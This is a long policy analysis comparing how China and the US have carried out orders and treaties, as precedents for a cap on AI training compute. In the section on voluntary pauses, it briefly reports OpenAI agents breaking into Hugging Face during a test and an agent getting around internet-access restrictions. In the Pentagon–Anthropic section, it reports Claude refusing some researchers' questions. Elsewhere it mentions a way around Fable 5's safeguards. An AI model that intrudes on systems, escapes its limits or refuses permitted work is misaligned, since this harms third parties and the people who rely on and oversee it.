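American local governments also behave differently when nobody is measuring pollution. Under the federal Clean Air Act, many sites measured particle pollution only once every six days, on a schedule published in advance. Using satellite data, *Unwatched Pollution* (Eric Zou, 2021) found that the air was about 1.6% cleaner on monitored days than on unmonitored days, although neither industry nor the weather should follow a six-day cycle.

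The difference was greatest when a city was at risk of breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local officials were helping to make the air cleaner. The measurements were accurate but came from unrepresentative days.

Zou's 1.6% and the 35% in China can't be used to compare the honesty of American and Chinese officials, because Zou measured a change in actual air pollution, while Greenstone and his colleagues measured false reporting of it. Both studies support the rule that inspectors in either country should not announce their visits or depend on readings from the people they are inspecting.

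### Speed, completeness and durability

China enforced its mining ban faster than any American procedure would allow. Sichuan's power companies were cutting off miners within a month of a single statement from a committee in Beijing, with no new law and no prospect of a lawsuit. China's leaders could probably close, within weeks, every known cluster capable of exceeding the reference ceiling.

How fully the orders were carried out depended on who measured compliance. Officials met large, visible targets quickly, but violations persisted where local people had a reason to protect them. These included bitcoin farms, optimistic pollution readings and, in eastern China, factories that used the banned refrigerant CFC-11. Even with incomplete compliance, the ban on bitcoin mining saved most of the electricity that mining had used, and the limit on sulphur cleaned the air somewhat. Partial compliance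 would achieve less under a compute cap, because a single training run can defeat it.

The orders lasted where Beijing kept funding enforcement. Pollution fell for years under permanent monitors and annual targets. Cryptocurrency miners, however, returned within months of the first campaign, and officials were still clearing them out of Xinjiang four years later. The purchasing guidance has held for more than a year, with help from Chinese chipmakers, which profit from it. Under a compute cap, few Chinese companies would profit from others' compliance, except developers too small to reach the limit.

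## How American orders on AI and chips were obeyed and reversed

Between October 2023 and November 2026 the American government issued five sets of orders on AI models and advanced chips. They are the best test of the claim that Washington can't command private companies, a common reason for preferring China as a partner. Companies mostly obeyed, sometimes within hours, but the government dropped three of the five sets. It revoked one after 15 months, abandoned another two days before companies had to comply, and lifted a third after 18 days. It is still defending a fourth in court, and the fifth took effect only in November.

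### Reports on the largest training runs

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 contained the American rule that most resembles the reference cap's register. It used the Defense Production Act to have the Commerce Department collect reports from any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is also the reference cap's ceiling. Companies had to describe how they protected such a model from theft and what their safety tests had found. They also had to declare clusters with a rated speed above 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The 100,000 chips in the worked example have exactly that combined speed, so their owner would have had to report them only after adding another chip.

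The order gave the department 90 days to require reports from developers, and in late January 2024 the White House announced that the department had done so under the act. This was much faster than the earlier example, which required a treaty, a statute and an agency rule and took almost three years. No developer is known to have sued. The main objections came from Republicans, whose 2024 platform promised to repeal the order as an obstacle to innovation.

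In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report every quarter on their plans for the next six months, so officials would normally have known about a 33-day run before it began. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Companies sent their reports in confidence, so outsiders can't tell how complete they were. Complying was also easy. The order did not stop anyone from training a model, and when Biden signed it, outsiders estimated that GPT-4, then the largest well-known model, had used about a fifth of the computing power set as the threshold. The episode is good evidence that a president can set up a register quickly and that his successor can close it in a day. It provides little evidence about whether companies would accept a limit on computing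 power.

### A chip rule that nobody enforced

Biden's last major measure on computing was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department published on 15 January 2025 under its export-control powers. It sorted countries into three groups: close allies could buy advanced American chips fairly freely, most other countries faced caps on imports, and China and other rivals remained barred. The rule also extended export controls to the unpublished weights of the most powerful models, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

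Companies had until 15 May to comply. Nvidia called the rule misguided, and the European Commission complained that it put some EU members in a worse group than others. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it.

The formal rescission came eighteen months later, with the new rule on rented computing in November 2026, according to the American law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the new rule as stating that its predecessor "has never been enforced". During those eighteen months, anyone judging American policy by its regulations would have found worldwide licensing requirements that no official applied.

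The same could happen to a compute cap, so Beijing would need to ask for evidence of enforcement, such as inspection records and penalties, as well as the text of the law. The department did announce its decision, which a government making a secret exemption would not do.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

In the third case, a company refused part of a government request. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's models since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

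The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply its models without the restrictions. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, excluding it from defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. The judge, Rita Lin, later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the designation treated it as a danger.

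Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency on his social network to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company, including work unrelated to defence.

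Federal agencies obeyed within hours. The office that buys for the civilian government suspended Anthropic's models, the personnel office blocked access, and State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Lin found that Hegseth had no legal power to order the wider boycott, but some customers acted before a court had ruled on it.

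Anthropic sued on 9 March and won a preliminary injunction on 26 March, 27 days after Trump's post. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and it complied with the injunction for five months. On 27 August Judge Lin made the injunction permanent. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had denied the company a hearing. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

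Hegseth had also designated the company under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), and Anthropic had to challenge that designation in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC. In April the court declined to suspend it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

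| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | FASCSA, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the company need hostile motives? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | Retaliation for public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Effect of skipped procedures | Serious enough to matter | Harmless |
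| Outcome | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The two courts had largely the same facts. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude, Anthropic's model, would refuse to cooperate in the middle of an operation. One reason was that Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at another agency. Lin had examined that incident and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The dissenting appeals judge thought that FASCSA, like the other law, required malicious intent.

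In October, 17 former national security officials asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. They argued that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before finding reasons for it (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court still had not decided, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would rehear the case. Until the court rules otherwise, the Pentagon can tell its contractors to remove Anthropic's products. Contractors have no duty to do so until a contracting officer instructs them in writing (Mondaq, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

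Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, and Anthropic never accepted the term he wanted, which suggests that an American company can defy the government and survive. But the Pentagon was trying to make a company drop its own limits, and it singled out one critic. A cap that applied equally to every developer would give companies much weaker grounds to claim retaliation. The rulings suggest that one court might uphold a cap based on old statutes while another struck it down, depending on a phrase such as "any person". A foreign government could not predict the outcome, which is another reason to put a cap in a new statute.

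### The letter of 12 June

Less than four months after refusing the Pentagon, Anthropic obeyed a different order on the day it arrived. On 9 June 2026 the company had released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with safeguards against hacking. The government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company cited in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn.

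At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required an export licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the more capable model without Fable's safeguards, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide that evening.

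#### How an export law reached a chatbot

To apply export controls to people typing questions into a website, Lutnick's letter relied on several steps, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

1. A 2018 statute lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
2. Its regulations let it inform a single company, by private letter, that certain exports need a licence because military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia might obtain them.
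3. The letter treated the AI models themselves as controlled technology. Earlier rules had covered only weights or source code.
4. It treated use of a model over the internet as a transfer of that technology, so every foreign user became an export.

Every step after the first is open to challenge. The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. The department had also published three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, saying that remote use of software is not an export unless the customer receives the technology or source code. Congress was then considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would hardly have been necessary if the department already controlled remote use.

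An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never before used its authority over emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters, unlike licence applications, don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, S&P Global (2026) reported. This meant that one cabinet member could act within a day.

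#### Eighteen days

Anthropic argued that the weakness officials had found was minor, that other public models could do the same things, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Two days after the order, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5, asked a federal court to strike down the order (The Next Web, 2026). The order affected the company's employees in Canada.

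Anthropic itself did not sue. Its engineers met officials almost every day, and on 26 June Lutnick let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

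This episode shows that Washington can sometimes command private companies. Anthropic took only an evening to shut down a product that it said was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, while Sichuan gave its bitcoin miners two days to close. Anthropic faced "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it disobeyed, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which made it a bad time to risk a prosecution. When the Pentagon threatened it in February, the main thing at stake was government business, which the company decided it could do without.

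The cutoff was quick partly because Anthropic runs its models on servers it controls, so a few people could end everyone's access. A training run is similar because one company directs it and its engineers can stop it in minutes.

#### What an export power can't do

The June order did not restrict training, and export law generally doesn't cover what American companies do at home. Lutnick's theory might give the department some control over training. If a model in training counts as controlled technology, the department could require a licence for every foreign engineer who works on it. American laboratories employ many foreign researchers, so this requirement could slow a training run badly. But a company could still finish the run with its American staff.

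A short order would also only delay a run, because developers save copies of a model as they train it and can restart from the latest one. If officials had stopped the 33-day run in the worked example for the 18 days that the June order lasted, the run would have finished on day 51.

It remains unsettled whether the Commerce Department had the power to issue the order. Lutnick lifted it a week after Legion LegalTech filed its complaint, so the courts had little time to decide. In the Pentagon case, a judge blocked the government's orders 17 days after the complaint. A developer under a ten-year cap would have far more reason to sue than one that could expect to negotiate its way out in a few weeks.

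Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government increasingly sets major policy in private letters to single companies instead of in rules that apply to all. Those letters resemble Beijing's private guidance on Nvidia chips and are nearly as easy to withdraw, but outsiders could learn more about the American order. Anthropic published its account on the day of the order, Reuters had seen a copy of the letter by the following Monday, and within about five weeks Kessler was answering hostile questions from Congress in public. If Washington had promised Beijing to issue such an order, Chinese officials could have confirmed from the news that it was issued and later withdrawn.

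The letter probably influenced other developers. An executive order of 2 June had invited, but not required, companies to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. After the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not optimal. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path.

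### Promises and pauses without an order

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI, goes further than the June invitation, but companies are just as free to ignore it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026), they promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, and reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

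The reported terms set no ceiling on training, and no court could hold Google to them. The accord could still help with a future cap, because outside auditors who already knew a company's clusters and records would have a head start as inspectors.

OpenAI went further on its own in the summer, after its AI agents, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported on 18 August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)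 that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

These pauses suggest that developers can stop even their most valuable training without going out of business. But they differ from obeying a cap because the companies chose what to stop, when to start again and what counted as a sufficient safeguard, and outsiders had to take their word that the chips were idle. Each company also paused after an embarrassing accident, when stopping served its interest in regaining trust. Under a cap, companies would have to stop even in years without accidents.

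Competition can weaken a longer-term safety promise, because a company that pauses alone loses customers to rivals that continue. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped the pledge in a version of its safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) explains that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

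That reasoning supports a cap that binds all developers, because such a cap removes the main disadvantage of stopping. But if American companies came to doubt Chinese compliance, they would have the same reason to abandon the cap that Anthropic had for abandoning its pledge, and they would press Congress and the president to release them.

### Chips for rent in other countries

The newest American order targets Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. The Commerce Department released the rule in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on the 19th. Anyone who supplies or holds advanced American chips now needs a licence if a data centre outside the United States will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The requirement applies in every foreign country, and American cloud companies are not exempt.

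The department sets the threshold at 12 million units of its own measure of chip performance, or about 750 H100s. At the 35% utilisation of the worked example, 750 H100s would need about 12 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, which is longer than the reference cap would last, so officials would not miss any single site that could break the cap. To stop companies from splitting a job across sites, the rule counts linked data centres together. Tencent's 15,000 B200 chips in the Japanese deal amount to roughly 50 times the threshold.

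Suppliers must also ask foreign data centres who their customers are and who owns those customers. If a data centre refuses or can't answer, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign of a breach. Over time these answers would provide much of the information needed for a register of rented chips, although the records would belong to private companies and the American government.

The main exemption covers systems that only rank or recommend products or content, such as shopping or social media feeds. A Chinese company might rent a large cluster for its recommendation system and then secretly train a language model on it. The supplier has to report these arrangements to the department, but an inspector would need to see what the chips were doing to detect the training.

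The rule applies to chips that American companies have already sold, some of which are in foreign-owned buildings. The department previously held that renting out computing power is not an export, and WilmerHale points out that the department had asked Congress for the Remote Access Security Act, which has not become law. A lawsuit would therefore raise much the same question that Legion LegalTech asked about Fable 5.

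The administration was also divided. The department's announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this unusual phrase as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue the rule. The Straits Times reported that Bessent played down his differences with Lutnick on 20 November and told CNBC that remote access "has been curtailed". His claim was optimistic, because the rule was only one day old.

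Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so their deadline is 17 February 2027. The department is taking comments on the rule until 19 January, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), which leaves it about four weeks to make changes before the deadline. The Diffusion Rule had a similar gap of months between publication and compliance, and the department dropped it two days before the compliance date.

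## International agreements that both countries had to carry out

China closed bitcoin mines and the United States restricted Fable 5 for their own reasons, without any agreement between them. Under a compute cap, each government would make a commitment to the other and watch how the other kept it. They have made several such commitments before. Treaties on chemical weapons, nuclear inspections and the ozone layer show how long each government takes to impose the rules on its own companies and how much it insists on exempting. Their bilateral agreements on hacking and trade show what happens when no outside body judges compliance.

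### The chemical weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans its members from developing, making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. It resembles a limit on AI computing power because it regulates private industry. Some ingredients of poison gas also go into ordinary products such as pesticides and inks, so companies that handle them above set quantities must register and report every year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the treaty has the most extensive and intrusive verification rules of any arms control agreement.

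China and the United States signed the treaty on the same day and both completed ratification four days before it took effect, but their domestic preparations had little in common.

| Step | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | 13 January 1993 | 13 January 1993 |
| Rules that bind companies | 27 December 1995 | 30 December 1999 |
| Legislature's approval | 30 December 1996 | 24 April 1997 |
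| Ratification complete | 25 April 1997 | 25 April 1997 |
| First declarations on industry | 1997, by China's own account | Spring 2000 |

China's State Council issued a regulation on controlled chemicals a year before the NPC Standing Committee approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, so ministries could already license producers and require them to report figures.

The treaty reached the US Senate in November 1993 and had 13 hearings. Its supporters postponed a vote in September 1996 because they were unsure they would win. The Senate later consented by 74 votes to 26, attaching 28 conditions that senators had negotiated with the White House. Congress also had to pass a law to implement the treaty, and the Senate approved a bill unanimously within a month of ratification. In November 1997 the House combined the bill with sanctions over Iran's missile programme, and President Clinton vetoed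 the combined bill in June 1998. Congress then put the Senate's text into a large spending bill, which Clinton signed on 21 October 1998, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Congress Finally Approves CWC Implementation Measures* (1998). Federal agencies proposed rules in July 1999 and issued them at the end of that year.

Every founding member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to declare its chemical industry by 29 May 1997. The United States missed that deadline by almost three years because no agency could make companies hand over the information until the implementing law and rules existed. It had not decided to break the treaty, so this was the kind of breach without bad faith that Chayes and Chayes describe.

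The worked example of the reference cap allowed 24 months between the treaty taking effect and the company in Virginia having to comply. The chemical weapons rules took 32 months. At that pace, the company would have to comply from September 2030 instead of January.

China's declaration was on time but may have been incomplete. The United States has questioned in its compliance reports whether China ever disclosed the whole history of its chemical weapons programme. China also did not make it a crime to manufacture or trade poisonous substances illegally until December 2001, three years after Congress set criminal penalties for chemical weapons.

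#### What Congress left out

In 1984 the United States had itself proposed inspections at any time and in any place, with no right of refusal. Vice President George Bush travelled to Geneva to present the idea, which shocked other governments, according to a paper from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Congress took a different view once the inspectors might come to American factories. The 1998 law includes these exceptions:

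- The president may refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, although the treaty has no such provision.
- Inspectors may not send chemical samples to laboratories outside the United States.
- Some by-products and waste streams are exempt from reporting and inspection, mainly to spare paper manufacturers.
- The government may not make its contractors waive their constitutional rights for the sake of the treaty.
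- Companies can seek compensation from the government if an inspector causes the loss of trade secrets.

Defenders of these clauses wanted to protect military secrets and commercial information. The treaty's supporters replied that a right to refuse inspections contradicted a basic premise of the agreement, and that other countries would use it as an excuse to write similar exceptions. No member is known to have requested a surprise inspection of a suspected site, so no president has had the chance to refuse one.

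Congress would probably treat a compute cap the same way. The law might let the president turn inspectors away from a data centre, and might forbid inspectors to take a chip's usage records out of the country. China could then claim both rights, and would have a stronger incentive to use them than a country with no illegal chemical weapons to hide.

The destruction of the American stockpile is better evidence of long-term commitment. The Chemical Weapons Convention gave members ten years to destroy their chemical weapons. Neither the United States nor Russia met that deadline, and both obtained extensions to 2012. The United States missed the second deadline too and finished in July 2023, under the fifth president since ratification. Republicans and Democrats had paid for an expensive, unpopular and technically difficult programme for 26 years after promising to complete it. They might well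 have done so without the treaty, since Congress had separately ordered the destruction, so their persistence partly reflects the selection effect that von Stein found among IMF members.

### Nuclear inspections on two sets of terms

China was also much quicker to bring the Additional Protocol into force, but it had agreed to far less. The protocol adds to the agreements that let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The agency drew up a model text in 1997 after discovering that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from its inspectors. Countries that adopt the model have to declare much more about their nuclear industries and admit inspectors at short notice.

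The five recognised nuclear powers did not have to accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol on inspections, because the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons allows them to keep their weapons. They did so to show other countries that inspections were bearable. China signed its protocol on 31 December 1998, and it entered into force on 28 March 2002. The US protocol entered into force on 6 January 2009, the last of the five to do so, according to the IAEA's *US Additional Protocol Enters into Force*.

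The American process took ten years and seven months. The early dates come from a Senate floor speech by Lugar (2004), who managed the protocol there, and the later ones from Crail's *U.S. Ratifies Additional Protocol*.

| Stage in the United States | Ended | Months taken |
|---|---|---|
| From signature on 12 June 1998 to the Senate receiving the text | 9 May 2002 | 47 |
| Senate consent | 31 March 2004 | 23 |
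| Senate passage of the implementing law | November 2006 | 31 |
| Agency rules and ratification | 6 January 2009 | 26 |

The Senate agreed to the protocol on condition that the president certify that procedures were in place to keep inspectors away from sensitive information. Five departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission then had to write rules. According to the Arms Control Association, they did so only after the president ordered it in February 2008. The longest delay came earlier, when Presidents Clinton and Bush held the signed text for nearly four years before it went to the Senate. The two-thirds rule therefore accounts for less of the total delay than one might assume.

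Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues (2009) suggest another reason for the delay in *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States*. The United States had promised to open many more sites than China, including several national laboratories, and had to work out how to separate civilian from military work at each one. The researchers worked at Los Alamos, a US government laboratory with an interest in presenting the United States favorably, but the differences they list appear in the agreements.

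The American protocol contains the entire model text plus a national security exclusion. The exclusion covers everything under the Defense Department, and the government can invoke it without giving a reason. China's protocol limits reporting to activities done for or with countries that have no nuclear weapons. It leaves out all the articles on short-notice access and environmental sampling, as well as one that would have let the agency ask China to confirm imports of certain equipment.

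If the two governments treated the reference cap this way, the United States would register its commercial clusters, admit inspectors to them and exempt any site the Pentagon named. China would report only the computing power it sold to foreigners and admit no inspectors. China would fully comply years before the United States did, but its promise would be worth very little to the United States.

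Even China's short version of the Additional Protocol took more than three years from signature to entry into force, and the NPC Standing Committee approved the chemical weapons treaty almost four years after China signed it. China's procedures would allow it to ratify a cap within three months, but its leaders have often been slow to act on arms control. The American delay would still be worse for a cap whose ten-year term began at signature. If the United States took as long as it did with the Additional Protocol, the cap would expire seven months before the country joined.

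### A banned gas that came back

China had a good record under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It joined in 1991, received money from a fund that richer countries pay into, and officially ended its production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 2010. Then one of the banned gases, CFC-11, began to reappear in the atmosphere. CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, calls this the first known substantive violation of the treaty.

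#### How scientists traced it

Thirteen remote stations around the world measure the concentration of CFC-11. Scientists know roughly how long the gas lasts in the atmosphere, so they can calculate how fast its concentration should fall once production stops. From about 2013 it fell more slowly than that. In May 2018 a group led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, although countries were reporting almost no production.

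The remote stations could place the source in East Asia but not in a particular country. To identify the country, scientists used stations on Jeju Island in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which lie downwind of China. When a plume of polluted air arrived, they used wind records to trace its path. In May 2019 they attributed at least 40–60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

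Old foam and refrigerators also leak CFC-11, so a rise in emissions does not by itself prove that someone is making it. But NOAA (2021) reports that emissions of two other chemicals from the same region rose and fell in a similar pattern. One is the raw material for CFC-11, and the other is usually made in the same process. This pattern made secret production by far the most likely explanation.

| Period | World emissions (thousand tonnes a year) | Emissions from eastern China (thousand tonnes a year) |
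|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| The years of high emissions, from 2014 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

The fall in eastern China accounts for about 60% of the worldwide fall by 2019, with an uncertainty of 30 percentage points either way. Nobody has identified where the rest of the extra gas came from, because large parts of the world have no station downwind.

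#### From denial to a crackdown

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group based in London, had meanwhile contacted Chinese foam makers and bought samples online. Its report *Blowing It* (2018) named 18 companies in ten provinces that used CFC-11 to make insulating foam and described this as common practice in the industry. The agency thought two sets of official rules had encouraged the companies. China had tightened fire and energy standards for buildings in 2012. From 2013 it also restricted the legal replacement for CFC-11, and the replacement became more expensive.

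China at first defended its industry. At a treaty meeting in July 2018, its delegation denounced the report, calling the accusations baseless and the group's methods illegal, though it praised the scientific paper that had started the affair (Yang 2024, *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*). By then officials had followed up on 19 named companies, found no evidence against nine and were still investigating nine others. Other governments pressed for more. Japan said it might struggle to keep paying as much into the fund if a country that received the money was still producing the gas.

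Within weeks the environment ministry announced nationwide inspections, though it also asked local authorities to check companies themselves, according to Reuters (2018). In November China admitted to the other members that its system for monitoring these chemicals was "extremely weak".

The drive that followed had the usual features of campaign enforcement, but the ministry also added permanent measures. China described them in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). From August to October 2018, inspectors visited 1,172 companies, six of which paid fines totalling 1.4 million yuan. Officials demolished two secret factories, one behind a seafood workshop in Liaoning, and a third in Henan in May 2019. That summer, inspectors from the ministry joined local staff in 11 provinces and cities. Portable detectors flagged samples from 37 of the 322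 companies tested, though a laboratory still had to confirm the results.

The ministry also sent teams to watch all 16 plants that produced the raw material as a by-product, in back-to-back two-week shifts. It required the plants to install meters that report online, and began planning its own network of air-monitoring stations, which was due to start work in 2022.

China's announcements were less consistent than its enforcement. *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances* (Hou, 2019) reports that a ministry centre said, in the month of the Henan demolition, that significant consumption of CFC-11 in China was "impossible".

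#### How much credit the crackdown deserves

Emissions fell faster than many scientists had expected. The crackdown probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because production in eastern China was already falling during 2017 and 2018, and the national campaign began only in August 2018. Some producers may have stopped when investigators began asking questions, or when prices became less favorable. Emissions were back to their earlier level by 2019, and either the campaign or producers' fear of it caused the rest of the decline.

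Inspectors found only a tiny part of the CFC-11 that air samples revealed. Chinese officials seized and destroyed 84 tonnes of it between 2010 and mid-2018, according to China Daily. NOAA estimates that by 2019 foam and other products in eastern China held about 75,000 tonnes more of the gas than before the breach, with a range from 46,000 to 112,000. The central estimate is about 900 times the amount officials had seized.

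This is the best-documented case of local practice departing from central policy. The illegal gas benefited small foam makers and the workshops that supplied them, while the national government gained nothing and lost face. Local officials either failed to notice or did not look. Foreign scientists found the breach about five years after it began. Beijing then took about four months to move from denial to admission, and brought emissions back down the year after.

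The United States had a similar problem earlier. After it ended CFC production in the mid-1990s, smugglers brought in thousands of tonnes for use in car air conditioners, much of it through Miami, and containing the trade took several years of prosecutions. Both cases suggest that banning a cheap product still in demand leads to a black market under either political system.

A compute cap would differ from the ozone case in two ways. The foam industry consists of thousands of small firms, whereas China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay that argues for American and Chinese cooperation on AI, puts the number of leading developers in both countries at about two dozen, so a breach should be easier to trace to its owner. But it would be harder to detect from abroad. The air carries CFC-11 from China to Korea, while a training run gives off only heat, which a station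 in Japan could not tell from an aluminium smelter's.

The ozone treaty has since had another compliance problem. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas that escapes when factories make a common refrigerant, and a 2016 amendment requires members to destroy it as far as they can. Measurements in *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* put eastern China's emissions at 8,000 tonnes in 2018 and 5,600 in 2023. Emissions fell, but by far less than they would have if the factories had been destroying the gas as promised.

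### The promise not to steal trade secrets

On 25 September 2015, in Washington, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama announced that neither government would hack to steal business secrets for its own companies, or knowingly support such theft. This is the closest precedent for an unverified promise of restraint between the two countries, because hacking is secret, takes place inside government buildings and benefits the state that does it. The pledge had no inspectors or penalties, but it was made under threat, as American officials had let it be known in the weeks before Xi's visit that they were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies.

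The security company FireEye, which investigates break-ins for corporate customers, published the most cited evidence in June 2016. It had tracked 72 groups that it believed to be based in China, and counted about 60 active break-ins by them in February 2013 and fewer than five in May 2016.

But the decline had started in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye offered several reasons: the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014, Xi was reorganising the armed forces and purging corrupt officers, and press reports had exposed some of the groups. The pledge may have confirmed a decision that Beijing was already making. CrowdStrike, a competitor of FireEye, reported attempted intrusions against American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the announcement, beginning the next day.

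The count of known break-ins also leaves out those that investigators missed. China moved much of this work from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were better at hiding. If the number of intrusions halved and investigators noticed half as large a share of them, the count would fall by three-quarters.

By 2018 American officials had concluded that China was breaking its promise. Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said in November that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits, although he accepted that attacks had fallen dramatically after 2015. In December the Justice Department charged two men with a long campaign to hack into companies through the firms that managed their computer systems, and linked the men to China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the allegations.

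The pledge probably reduced theft for two or three years. Its decline coincided with the trade war that Trump began in 2018, after which Beijing had less to lose by angering the United States. The change of government in Washington does not explain everything, though, because the alleged hacking campaign had never stopped.

The wording also gave China a defence. The pledge covered theft meant to give companies a commercial advantage, but allowed spying for national security. A stolen jet engine design can serve both purposes, much as one training run can serve both a company and an army.

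### What China bought under Phase One

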